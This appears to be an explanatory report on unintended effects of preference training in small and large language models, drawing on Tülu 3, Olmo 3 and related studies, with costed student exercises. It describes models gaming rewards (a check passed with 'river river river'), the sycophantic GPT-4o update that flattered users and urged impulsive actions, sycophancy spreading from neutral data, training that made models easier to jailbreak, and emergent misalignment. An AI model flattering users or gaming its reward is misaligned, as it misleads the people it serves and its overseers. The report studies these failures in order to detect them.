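A program that checks arithmetic doesn't give higher scores to long or flattering answers, so RLVR removes one source of overoptimization. Even so, Lambert and colleagues saw overoptimization while developing Tülu 3. As they weakened the KL penalty, the model moved further from its starting point, and its average score across all benchmarks usually dropped. When they tested adding a reward model's scores to the program's, however, the run with the largest KL had the highest average. Those results were noisy, so one good run is weak evidence that the drift helped.

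The problem in these runs differs from the problem in 2022. The program accurately checked whether answers to mathematics problems were correct, but it measured nothing else. Some 8-billion-parameter runs reached 89.4 on GSM8K and 84.8 on IFEval, compared with 87.6 and 82.4 for the released model. Lambert and colleagues did not release the models from those runs because they tended to do worse on other benchmarks. At both 8 and 70 billion parameters, they chose a checkpoint from before the end of the run.

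A program can also check a task incompletely. Lambert and colleagues report overoptimization on prompts with constraints, where the program checks the constraint but not the rest of the response. In an invented example, a prompt asks for a short poem that uses the word "river" at least three times, and the response "river river river" passes the check.

Countdown leaves less room for such tricks, because an equation that uses the given numbers and reaches the target is a complete answer. But a student who measures only Countdown can't see the other harm, the loss of unrelated skills, so the run with the highest reward always looks best. Lambert and colleagues would have reached the same conclusion if they had looked only at GSM8K.

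### One model as both teacher and examiner

The CS224R student who worked alone trained the supposed GRPO model on Nemotron's scores and then used Nemotron to compute the final win rate. That win rate cannot show overoptimization, because the reward and the supposed truth are the same number. Experiments with a gold model can show it because the proxy and the gold standard can disagree.

In the worked example's β = 0.4 column, moving from a KL of 20 to 80 lowers the true gain from 1.79 to 1.11. Gao and colleagues found that proxy scores eventually grow roughly in proportion to √KL, so the proxy score would about double over the same range. A student who sees only the proxy score would report steady progress and choose the worse model.

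Using a 70-billion-parameter judge probably delays the peak in actual quality, but the student still has no way to tell whether the model has passed it. If Nemotron scores confident answers slightly too high, training will push the model towards confidence, and the scores will rise even if the answers are no better.

The student's DPO run avoided this problem because it used GPT-4's labels. But a second model helps only if it makes different mistakes. Raychev and colleagues point out that their judges and gold model are from the same family and that the judges learned from the gold model's labels, so they may share preferences that people don't have.

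### OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o

Something similar can happen in a company with far more data. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI began restoring the previous version three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

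The reinforcement learning behind the update combined many rewards for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, made changes to memory and used newer data. Each change had looked good on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

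An invented example shows how this can happen without any single reward getting worse. Suppose the primary reward is 1 point higher for a candid answer than for a flattering one, while the reward from user ratings is 2 points higher for the flattering one. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the candid answer leads by 0.4. Changing the weights to 0.6 and 0.4 puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.2, and training starts to favor it.

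Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released it. The A/B test drew partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal OpenAI had just added to training. The test was therefore probably poor at catching a model that had learned to please its raters, though OpenAI does not draw this connection itself.

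This is a less clear example of overoptimization than the laboratory cases. OpenAI published no curve of quality against KL, so outsiders can't tell whether the model trained for too long or whether the new mix of rewards was wrong from the start. If the mix was wrong, stopping earlier would have reduced the damage without fixing the cause.

The 2022 experiments also leave out the kind of error that seems to have mattered most here, the gap between the labels and what people really want. Gao and colleagues measured the gap between a proxy and the labels it learned from, and acknowledged that their set-up doesn't capture the other. A thumbs-up can accurately record that a user liked an answer, even if the answer was bad for the user. A student with one clean proxy can learn why true quality peaks, but not how to balance a dozen signals that each accurately measure something different. OpenAI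 has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would block a launch over a behaviour problem even when A/B tests look good.

### Do recent recipes still use a KL penalty?

The evidence was already mixed in 2022 for the claim, taught to students, that a KL penalty protects against overoptimization. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty made the gold score level off earlier but did not improve it at any given KL, so it worked much like stopping the run sooner. They cautioned that this result could depend on their settings.

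Tülu 3 kept the penalty in RLVR, but *Olmo 3* removed it on the grounds that this lets the model change more freely and caused neither overoptimization nor instability. The Olmo 3 recipe still uses truncated importance sampling, and clipping that allows slightly larger increases in a token's probability than decreases. Programs also check the answers to about four fifths of the prompts, which leaves less for the model to exploit.

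None of these does quite the same job as the penalty. Clipping limits how much a model can change in each update, but the changes can compound. If each update can raise a token's probability by 20%, ten updates can raise it more than sixfold. Truncated importance sampling corrects a technical error and has no effect on a bad reward.

The claim that overoptimization did not occur also deserves some caution. A judge model, Qwen3 32B, scores the responses to the remaining fifth of the prompts, which cover general chat. The longer run for Olmo 3.1 Think lost the gains DPO had made on AlpacaEval, which also tests chat. The model may have learned to write responses that Qwen3 32B scores higher but AlpacaEval's judge scores lower, or the training on mathematics and instructions may have changed its style. The scores alone don't show which explanation is right.

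Dropping the penalty makes theoretical sense when a program checks the answers. The optimal model under the penalized objective multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(*r*/β), up to a constant. If a correct answer earns 1 point and β is 0.1, its odds rise by a factor of about 22,000. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time would then solve it more than 99% of the time, so the penalty barely limits accuracy. The penalty does preserve the relative frequencies of different correct answers. Without it, a model that always writes the same correct answer scores as well as one that varies, so *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) treats the penalty as necessary for a well-behaved optimum.

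Learned rewards are riskier, because that same factor also favours any bad response that the judge overrates. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a run with a judge model in which the true reward collapsed just as the gradients grew. It proposes replacing the KL penalty with a penalty on large gradients, which favours solutions where a small change in the model has little effect on the reward. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps a KL penalty but makes it depend on whether the answer is correct, so that training preserves what the model already does well while letting it change elsewhere.

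The KL penalty may also be useful for reasons unrelated to the reward. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) reports that it can stabilize asynchronous training. But this depends on how the code estimates KL. An estimate that is correct on average can still produce a biased gradient, and some common set-ups made training unstable or caused it to collapse. A student who compares runs with and without the penalty may therefore be measuring the effect of how the code estimates KL more than the effect of the penalty itself.

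## Which side effects show up in a small pipeline, and which do not?

Preference training also changes behaviour that nobody intended to change. The side effects in the students' reports are mostly padding and repetition. Published checkpoints of larger models show others, including lost refusals, more agreement with mistaken users and weaker factual recall. Some of these also occur in models with one or two billion parameters, so a student who sees only padding may not have run a test that would detect them.

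### Longer answers

The student whose half-billion-parameter model kept repeating "Confidence: 95%" may have trained it for too long. Padding occurs in both small and large pipelines because chosen responses tend to be longer than rejected ones. Before filtering, the chosen response was at least 538 tokens longer in about a fifth of the judged pairs for Olmo 3 Instruct, and at least 564 tokens longer in about a fifth of the delta-learning pairs. Judge models tend to prefer long responses and larger models tend to write them, so the length bias arises with or without a judge.

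The CS224R student tried to shorten responses by adding a penalty to the loss. The Allen Institute instead filtered the data, limiting the chat and multi-turn pairs to those whose two responses differed in length by no more than 100 tokens. According to *Olmo 3*, this made responses much shorter but lowered scores on mathematics benchmarks, where writing out more steps helps. The developers accepted the lower scores because they almost always preferred the model with shorter responses when they tried it themselves.

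The model with shorter responses did better after reinforcement learning, and its training was steadier. The developers suspect that a concise model makes better use of a fixed limit on response length, which was about 8,000 tokens for the 7-billion-parameter version. A student who stops after DPO would see the lower mathematics scores but not the later benefit.

Length bias can also mislead people about accuracy. Geng and Lambert describe a model that did better on hallucination benchmarks but seemed to hallucinate more when people used it, and they trace the problem to length bias.

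### Safety scores can move either way

Tülu 3 became less safe after SFT, while the Olmo 3 reasoning models became safer. The table shows each model's average score on a set of safety tests, where higher is better.

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| Tülu 3 405B | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |
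| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 |

The five models that started above 87 all ended lower, and the two that started around 65 ended higher. This may be partly because a high score has more room to fall. But both models that started low are reasoning models, so the type of model could matter as much as the starting score.

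The amount of safety data doesn't explain the pattern. Safety prompts made up about 10% of the preference data for Olmo 3 Instruct and 6% for Olmo 3 Think, yet DPO lowered the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model's safety score and slightly raised the Think model's. The longer reinforcement-learning run for Olmo 3.1 Think raised its safety score from 68.8 to 83.6, even though the training data had no safety category.

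An average safety score can also combine gains and losses. Lambert and colleagues used six safety tests for Tülu 3. More than half of the 8-billion-parameter model's total decline came from Do-Anything-Now, a set of 300 jailbreak prompts. Its score there fell from 88.3 after SFT to 69.7 after DPO and 62.0 after RLVR. On HarmBench, where the harmful requests are undisguised, it fell only from 98.4 to 94.7. On XSTest it rose from 90.4 to 93.3. More than half of the XSTest prompts are harmless requests that look dangerous, such as those that use violent words figuratively, so a model can improve there by refusing less. The final Tülu 3 was therefore easier to jailbreak than the SFT model, but it may also have refused fewer harmless requests.

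*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) compares models before and after training and finds that SFT made them significantly more harmful, while RLVR made almost no difference on average. RLVR could still make a particular model less safe, because gains and losses can cancel out in an average. For example, Tülu 3 8B lost 1.7 points during RLVR, while Olmo 3 Think 7B gained 3.0 during its reinforcement learning.

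A win rate would hide most of this. Suppose 2% of the prompts in a chat test are jailbreaks and the model's refusal rate on them falls from 88% to 62%. Even if every lost refusal turned a win into a loss, the win rate would fall by only about half a point. A small improvement on the other prompts would more than offset this, and safety gains would be just as hard to see. In Tülu 3 8B, the win rate on AlpacaEval nearly tripled during DPO while resistance to Do-Anything-Now fell by almost 19 points.

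In models small enough for a course, safety also depends on the training data. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) tested this with GCG, an automated search for text that makes a model comply with harmful requests. Filtering the training data lowered vulnerability to GCG from 47.7 to 37.0 in a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen 3 and from 38.0 to 30.3 in a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Removing random examples didn't help, and neither model clearly got worse at general knowledge or following instructions.

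### Training a model to refuse can make it comply

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, used DPO solely to make models refuse unsafe requests, but the models refused less often. The researchers sampled two responses to each unsafe prompt from the model itself and marked refusals as preferred over other responses. DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, with similar drops on new prompts.

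The models already refused most of these requests, so for over 70% of the prompts both responses were refusals. DPO then trained the models to prefer one refusal over the other. Both refusals can become less likely as the gap between them widens, which leaves more probability for responses that comply.

The effect is easiest to follow with one-word responses. A language model represents each word *z* as a vector *W_z* and gives the word a higher score the better this vector matches the model's internal state. DPO shifts that state towards the chosen word's vector and away from the rejected word's, so each score changes in proportion to

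$$\langle W_z,\ W_c - W_r \rangle$$

where *c* is the chosen word and *r* the rejected one. For a simplified example, replace the vectors with single numbers: 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". If "No" is chosen and "Never" rejected, the difference is −1 − (−2) = 1. One step then changes the scores by 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". The gap between "No" and "Never" has widened as intended, but the word that gained is "Yes".

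Something similar happened in OLMo-1B, the smallest model Razin and colleagues tested and one small enough for a classroom. When they trained it to prefer "No" to "Never" on a single prompt, the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. They got similar results with IPO, which CS224R students now use.

For longer responses, they derived a similarity score from the model's hidden states, the internal vectors it computes at each token:

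$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_c, H_r \rangle - \|H_c\|^2$$

*H_c* and *H_r* are the sums of the hidden states over the chosen and rejected responses. A higher score means the model represents the two responses more similarly. Razin and colleagues trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, with scores varying across groups. The probability of the chosen responses fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. On the refusal data, training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them.

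A student can easily see response probabilities fall in a 1-billion-parameter model, but it is harder to tell whether this does any damage. In open-ended chat, the lost probability may go to responses that are just as good. When a refusal loses probability, it is clear whether the response that replaces it is worse, so a safety test can reveal harm that a general chat test would miss.

### Sycophancy from pairs that contain none

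Making the two responses more different can avoid this problem, but it can also teach the model being trained unwanted differences between the models that wrote them. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found this in Olmo 3 Instruct in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study could answer correctly. After each correct answer, the user replied with one of 11 challenges, such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again." The sycophancy rate is how often the model switched to a wrong answer.

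For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct, the rate rose from 12.5% after SFT to 31.6% after DPO and 33.0% after reinforcement learning. Training on only the judged pairs gave 21.1%, while training on only the delta-learning pairs gave 38.1%, so delta learning contributed most of the rise.

Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen responses in those pairs, gave in to 13.6% of the challenges. Qwen3 0.6B, which wrote the rejected ones, gave in to 0.6%. Blank and colleagues suggest that DPO rewards whatever is more typical of the 32B model than of the 0.6B model. Giving in is 22 times as common in the 32B model, so it is a strong sign that a response came from that model. In their account, the log-ratio of the two models' rates should predict how often the student model gives in.

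They tested this by training 15 models on responses from different pairs of teachers, with both teachers in each pair from the same family. These are some of the results, for models that all started from the same SFT model, which had a rate of 12.5%.

| Chosen model and its rate | Rejected model and its rate | Log-ratio | Rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, 13.6% | Qwen3 0.6B, 0.6% | 3.1 | 38.1% |
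| Qwen3 4B, 6.7% | Qwen3 0.6B, 0.6% | 2.4 | 28.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 44.9% | Llama 3.2 1B, 24.2% | 0.6 | 22.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B, 46.4% | OLMo 2 32B, 27.1% | 0.5 | 17.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B, 27.1% | OLMo 2 7B, 46.4% | −0.5 | 11.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 24.2% | Llama 3.1 8B, 44.9% | −0.6 | 5.1% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, 0.6% | Qwen3 32B, 13.6% | −3.1 | 0.6% |

The log-ratio explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. A teacher's own rate matters little, as the second row shows. Qwen3 4B was less sycophantic than the SFT model, but training the SFT model to prefer Qwen3 4B's responses more than doubled the SFT model's sycophancy rate, because the model that supplied the rejected responses was even less sycophantic.

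Model size could be another explanation, since the larger teacher in the Qwen and Llama families is usually also the more sycophantic one. In the OLMo 2 pairs, the smaller model is more sycophantic, and preferring its responses gave the higher rate. The difference was only six points, so this is modest evidence against the size explanation.

Reversing the labels on the original pairs nearly eliminated sycophancy, but it isn't a practical fix because accuracy on MMLU, the general knowledge test the questions came from, fell from 56.3% to 39.3%. Much of that loss came from long answers that hit the length limit before naming a choice. Among the answers that named one, accuracy still fell from about 57% to 50%.

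Reading the data would not have revealed the problem. About 4% of the examples were multi-turn conversations, and a search found only 11 in which the user made a factual correction, none of which showed sycophancy. Chosen responses agreed with the user's view slightly less often than rejected ones (5.9% versus 6.4%). When only one response in a pair endorsed a user's false belief, it was chosen 10.6% of the time.

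Blank and colleagues used the model's internal activations to find the examples most associated with the change, but removing as many as 60,000 of them did not reduce sycophancy either. In earlier research, removing 30,000 examples found by the same method had eliminated 63% of a different unwanted behaviour. The signal therefore seems to be spread thinly over the whole dataset.

Six methods related to DPO, including IPO, KTO and SimPO, also raised the rate, to between 32% and 45%. SFT on the chosen responses alone raised it to only 21.3%, which suggests that the contrast between the two teachers matters more than the content of the chosen responses.

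Tülu 3 shows that sycophancy doesn't always rise during preference training. In the official 8-billion-parameter model, the rate fell from 11.4% after SFT to 7.0% after DPO and 5.3% after RLVR. A judge had chosen between responses from many models, so the preferred responses didn't come from one particularly sycophantic model. When Blank and colleagues kept the Tülu 3 prompts but replaced the responses with ones from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B, the rate rose to 27.0%, so neither the base model nor the prompts had kept Tülu 3's rate low.

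### Would a half-billion-parameter model become sycophantic?

Nobody has shown this kind of transfer in a classroom-sized model. Blank and colleagues trained only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and their scaling experiment varied the number of preference pairs but not model size.

That experiment still suggests why a student might miss the effect. The rate was 12.5% before DPO. After DPO, it was 14.3% with 10,000 delta-learning pairs, 17.9% with 20,000, 27.3% with 50,000 and 31.1% with 75,000. One CS224R team trained on 10,000 pairs, so it would have seen a rise of less than two points even with a 7-billion-parameter model and the data that caused the problem.

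Students also tend to use preference data that are less likely to cause sycophancy. UltraFeedback and the OLMo 2 preference data, like Tülu 3's, come from a judge choosing among responses from many models. A student who finds no increase in sycophancy could easily attribute this to the model's small size when the data are the reason.

Small models can be sycophantic, despite the 0.6% rate for Qwen3 0.6B. Llama 3.2 1B, which isn't much larger, gave in 24.2% of the time, and Qwen3 0.6B itself gave in 59.1% of the time when the user named a specific wrong answer, as in "No, the answer is B." These results don't show that DPO on neutral pairs would make small models defer more.

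The wording of the challenge matters for the larger models too. When the user named a wrong answer, Olmo 3 Instruct gave in 97.5% of the time after SFT and 96.7% after DPO. A test using only that kind of challenge would have shown a very sycophantic model but no effect of DPO.

Lucky guesses would complicate a sycophancy test on a very small model. Qwen3 0.6B answers 41.6% of MMLU's four-option questions correctly, and random guessing would give 25%. If it answers some questions reliably and guesses the rest at random, it gets about 22% right reliably and another 19% or so by luck. Nearly half of its correct answers would then be guesses, and abandoning a guess when a user objects is not necessarily sycophantic. Blank and colleagues reduced this problem by using only questions that all 49 of their models got right.

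### Models that give the wrong name

A model trained on another model's responses may also give that model's name as its own. Geng and Lambert list "My name is ChatGPT / Deepseek / Qwen" among the data problems they met while working on open models. They don't say how often it happened or in what size of model, so we don't know how small a model can be and still have this problem.

For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute removed SFT examples that mentioned other developers and added a small set written for Olmo, including 290 identity prompts for the Think models. In the preference data for Think, it filtered only the chosen responses, because a mistake in a rejected response may provide a useful contrast. For example, a rejected response containing "I am Qwen" could teach the model not to say it.

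SmolTalk, the SFT data that CS224R students used in 2025, includes many responses from other models, among them Llama 3.1 405B, so a half-billion-parameter model trained on it could also give another model's name as its own. But a wrong name after training wouldn't prove that the SFT data caused it, since the base model may already have been trained on many ChatGPT conversations from the web. To check, the student would have to ask the base model its name too. A reward model that scores ordinary chat responses would rarely score an answer to that question.

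### Less variety in the answers

Training that makes good responses more likely can also make a model's responses less varied. Suppose a model solves one problem 60% of the time and another 5% of the time. With one attempt at each, it solves 32.5% of them on average, but with 256 attempts at each it will almost certainly solve both. If training raises the first rate to 100% and lowers the second to zero, the average with one attempt rises to 50%, but the model now solves only one of the two problems even with 256 attempts at each.

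*The Invisible Leash* (2025) reports this pattern for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It compares SFT with DAPO, a version of GRPO, on the same mathematics data. On the Minerva benchmark, the DAPO model solved 40.8% of problems with one attempt and the SFT model solved 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the DAPO model solved 55.2% and the SFT model solved 66.9%. On four of six benchmarks, DAPO reduced the number of problems the model could solve in 256 attempts, while SFT reduced it on none.

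Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. When the Allen Institute trained the base version of Olmo 3 7B directly with reinforcement learning on mathematics, the model's results improved both with one attempt and with 32. The two experiments differ in model, data and number of attempts, so it's hard to say why their results differ.

The clearest measurements come from 7-billion-parameter models answering mathematics problems, but the same test would work with a half-billion-parameter model on Countdown. A course that reports only average reward will miss the loss of variety, because the reward can rise as variety falls. Chat responses can also become repetitive in a way that counting solved problems would not detect. In Raychev and colleagues' experiment, for example, most of the high-rated stories opened with the same line.

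### Skills that get worse

Training for one skill can weaken another as early as SFT. In the Allen Institute's tests on OLMo 2, adding mathematics data raised the MATH score from 6.6 to 14.2 but lowered the IFEval score from 61.7 to 54.0. Adding safety data lowered a coding score from 23.2 to 14.0.

Later stages can also have opposite effects on the same skill. All four Olmo 3 models improved at factual recall during DPO and got worse at it during reinforcement learning.

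| PopQA score | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 16.5 | 20.7 | 14.1 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 20.8 | 24.7 | 23.7 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 |

PopQA asks about little-known people and things. Repeated evaluations typically differ by only about 0.16 points, so evaluation noise is unlikely to explain these changes. Two of the four models ended below their SFT score, which a student who tested only after DPO would not have predicted. The reinforcement-learning data had no category for factual recall, so the models may have lost some factual recall while training on other tasks. In Tülu 3 8B, by contrast, the PopQA score hardly changed at any stage.

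Losses at one model size may not occur at another. Tülu 3's coding score on BigCodeBench fell after both DPO and RLVR at 8 billion parameters, but at 70 billion it rose from 12.2 after SFT to 23.0 after DPO, then fell only to 21.6 after RLVR. A very small model may show no loss because it solves almost none of the coding tasks to begin with, so its score can't fall much.

*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracked unintended behaviors that Tülu 3 learned from its SFT data. DPO and RLVR strengthened some and weakened others, with no clear pattern, but generally didn't remove them. The order of the stages alone is therefore not enough to predict what will happen to a side effect.

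### Broad changes in very small models

Broad side effects can appear in small models. One example is emergent misalignment, in which a model behaves badly in many situations after narrow training on harmful examples, such as bad medical advice. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo et al., 2025) reports it in models with as few as half a billion parameters.

A more recent study, *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), measured emergent misalignment in three models, each trained narrowly in medicine, finance or sports. The models gave misaligned answers to 27% to 35% of prompts outside their training area. The study also compared the probabilities of fixed good and bad answers before and after training, and the bad ones had gained in nearly every pair. Because this measure doesn't depend on the model writing a coherent answer, it could be useful for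 a half-billion-parameter model whose own answers are hard to judge. However, the fixed answers all came from the medical model and may suit it best.

Given this evidence, it would be unwise to assume that a classroom model is too small for sycophancy to spread through neutral data. But the training signal is much stronger in emergent misalignment, where the examples are openly harmful and all push in the same direction. In Blank and colleagues' data, no single pair looks sycophantic, and the effect took tens of thousands of pairs to build up. A half-billion-parameter model could learn from the first kind of data and still fail to learn from the second.

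## What can a course add within a student budget?

A course can't afford to run the Olmo 3 pipeline, but its budget can cover several experiments that show what students would miss in one small run. The four exercises below would cost about $90 in total if every run worked the first time. Students on the courses described earlier have $100 to $250 each, which leaves some room for mistakes.

| Exercise | Expected result | Cost |
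|---|---|---|
| Test the public SFT, DPO and final versions of one model | Some skills improve while others get worse | $4 |
| Train on strong-over-weak pairs and on the same pairs with the labels reversed, with three seeds each | The labels make more difference than the seed | $24 |
| Train against a reward model and rate saved checkpoints with a different judge | The reward keeps rising after the judge's ratings level off or fall | $13 |
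| Compare SFT with DPO at three model sizes, with three seeds each | The better method changes with size | $47 |

### What the money buys

Modal, a company that rents out GPUs by the second, charges $0.54 an hour for a T4, $2.69 for an A100 with 80 GB of memory and $4.29 for an H100. For $100, a student could therefore rent the T4 for 185 hours, the A100 for 37 or the H100 for 23. Eight processor cores and 64 GiB of ordinary memory add $0.89 an hour, which brings the A100 to $3.58. Modal can interrupt machines rented at these prices, so students should save their work often. Machines it won't interrupt cost three times as much.

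Other companies may be cheaper. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) also gives a median advertised price of $3.53 for mid-October.

Training speed is harder to estimate. Huynh (2026), in *Tinker Model Pricing*, estimates that one A100 can process 14 million tokens an hour when training low-rank adapters for an 8-billion-parameter model. Huynh calls this conservative, but writes for a company that rents out GPUs and benefits if renting looks cheap. A 1-billion-parameter model should train faster, even when all its weights are updated. The costs in the table assume that an A100 trains every model at 14 million tokens an hour and generates 2,000 tokens a second. Students should check both figures with a short test before relying on them.

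### Comparing public checkpoints

The cheapest exercise needs no training, because Ai2 has released checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct from after SFT, after DPO and after reinforcement learning. Students can run the same tests on all three. Factual recall should rise after DPO and fall after reinforcement learning, and the model should give in to mistaken users more than twice as often after DPO as it did after SFT.

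Recall should rise by about 4 points after DPO, but this is hard to detect with 500 questions because the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points. With 2,000 questions, the standard error is 1.2 points. The change in sycophancy is large enough to detect with 500 challenges.

Students should also use several kinds of test. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, Ai2 reports MATH scores of 95.6, 95.9 and 96.1 after the three stages, and IFBench scores of 37.0, 34.4 and 47.6. Someone who tested only mathematics might think the later stages did almost nothing. But Think models are expensive to test because their responses are long. If responses averaged 10,000 tokens, the $4 exercise would cost about $60.

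### Reversing the labels, with the full cost

For this exercise, students take 10,000 prompts and collect one response to each prompt from both the 1.5-billion and 0.5-billion-parameter instruct versions of Qwen 2.5. They then run DPO on the public SFT version of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, labeling the larger model's responses as preferred in three runs and the smaller model's in the other three. If each prompt has 100 tokens and each response has 400, one pass over the pairs covers 10 million tokens.

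| Step | Tokens | A100-hours | Cost at $3.58 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate 20,000 responses | 8 million | 1.1 | $4.00 |
| Compute the reference model's probabilities once | 10 million | 0.7 | $2.60 |
| Six DPO runs | 60 million | 4.3 | $15.30 |
| Test the SFT model and the six new ones on GSM8K and 500 instructions | 3.8 million | 0.5 | $1.90 |
| Total | 81.8 million | 6.6 | $23.80 |

Even if failed runs and debugging doubled the bill, it would stay under $50. Modal gives each user $30 of free computing a month, which would cover the exercise if nothing went wrong.

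The runs with the original labels should score higher. If both versions raise the GSM8K score, part of the gain must come from something other than the labels, such as practice with the answer format. Most of the evidence for delta learning comes from larger models, so an instructor can't promise a particular result at this size.

Three seeds are enough to show students that results can vary with the seed alone, but they give only a rough estimate of how much. The spread also depends on the training settings. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) tested classifiers for unsafe prompts with 15 seeds per method, and changing the learning rate cut one method's standard deviation from 1.99 points to 0.65. With three seeds per version, the difference between two versions' averages would have a standard error of 1.6 points at the higher standard deviation and 0.5 at the lower. Students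 should therefore choose a learning rate before they spend money on running multiple seeds.

Hosted training would cost more. Tinker, the service that CSE 5525 uses, bills by the token, and Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists a rate of $0.44 per million tokens for training Qwen3-8B. Students who run the reference pass through a training client would pay the same rate for it, so the 70 million tokens of DPO would cost $31. Recomputing the reference probabilities in every run would raise that to $53.

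CSE 5525 required Llama-3.2-1B, which Tinker retired in June 2026. Thinking Machines' *Model Deprecations* recommends replacing it with Qwen3.5-9B-Base, which has about nine times as many parameters. The same DPO runs would cost $102 on that model, more than a CS224R student's entire credit in 2025. An instructor who wants to reuse an exercise next year is safer with a model that students can download.

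### Bringing in a second judge

To see overoptimization, students could train a small reward model on 10,000 pairs labelled by people, then run 300 steps of RLOO against it without a KL penalty and save a checkpoint every 50 steps. With 64 responses per step, this takes about three A100-hours, or $11.

A judge model from another family then compares each checkpoint's responses with the SFT model's on 200 prompts. It should compare each pair in both orders, because judges can favour whichever response comes first. At about 1,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens each, the 2,400 comparisons would cost about $1.40 on Tinker with GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. That model would be a poor choice if GPT-4 had labelled the training pairs, since two OpenAI models may favour the same kinds of responses.

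The judge's ratings may never fall, because 300 steps may be too few to reach the peak. With 200 prompts, the win rate has to fall by about 10 points before students can distinguish the change from chance. Students should also read some of the late responses themselves, which costs nothing and may reveal a fault that neither model detects.

### Changing the model size

The most compute-intensive exercise compares SFT with DPO on GSM8K for Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. If the pattern in Li's study holds, SFT will score higher at 1.5 billion and DPO at 7 billion. Students make the preference pairs by sampling eight responses to each of about 7,500 training problems. The exercise takes about 13 A100-hours for all three sizes, and sampling the responses takes nearly half of that time.

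A student with $100 should probably leave this one out. The other three cost about $41, or about $82 if everything has to run twice. In CSE 5525, students work in teams of two or three and each member has $250, so a team could easily afford all four.

The 7-billion-parameter model also creates a memory problem. Full training usually needs about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, gradients and optimizer state, plus memory for the text being processed. A 1.5-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 24 GB, but a 7-billion-parameter model needs about 112 GB, more than one A100 has. Students would have to use adapters for the largest model, and they should then use adapters for the smaller ones too. Otherwise a difference between model sizes could come from the training method.

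### Are low-rank adapters a fair substitute?

In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), each adapter corrects a weight matrix *W* by adding the product of two thin matrices, *A* and *B*:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

The rank *r* limits how complicated the correction can be, and α sets its scale. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, while its rank-32 adapter has 262,144, or 1.6% as many.

The best-known case for adapters is Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, which Schulman and colleagues published in September 2025. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with ranks from 1 to 512 and tuned the learning rate separately for each. In one pass over the Tülu 3 SFT data, high-rank adapters reached about the same loss as full training. Low-rank adapters kept up at first but fell behind once they ran out of capacity. On a 1-billion-parameter model, adapters did better than full training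 on one dataset and worse on another.

In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even a rank-1 adapter matched full training. Schulman and colleagues explain this by the small amount of information in the rewards relative to the adapter's size. If each response's reward carries one bit of information, 10,000 problems with 32 responses each supply 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-parameter Llama has 3 million parameters.

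They did not test DPO, and the counting argument doesn't apply directly to it. A preference label is also a single bit, but DPO changes the probability of every token in both responses. In delta learning the label is always the same, so all the information is in the text of the responses.

Thinking Machines sells only adapter training on Tinker, so independent tests are valuable. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that full training had an equal or lower validation loss in all 72 matched comparisons, but that adapters typically achieved 98% of full training's improvement. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, the first comparison of the two methods was inconclusive. They proved equivalent only after a change of learning rate, with adapters at 84.45% and full training at 84.07%.

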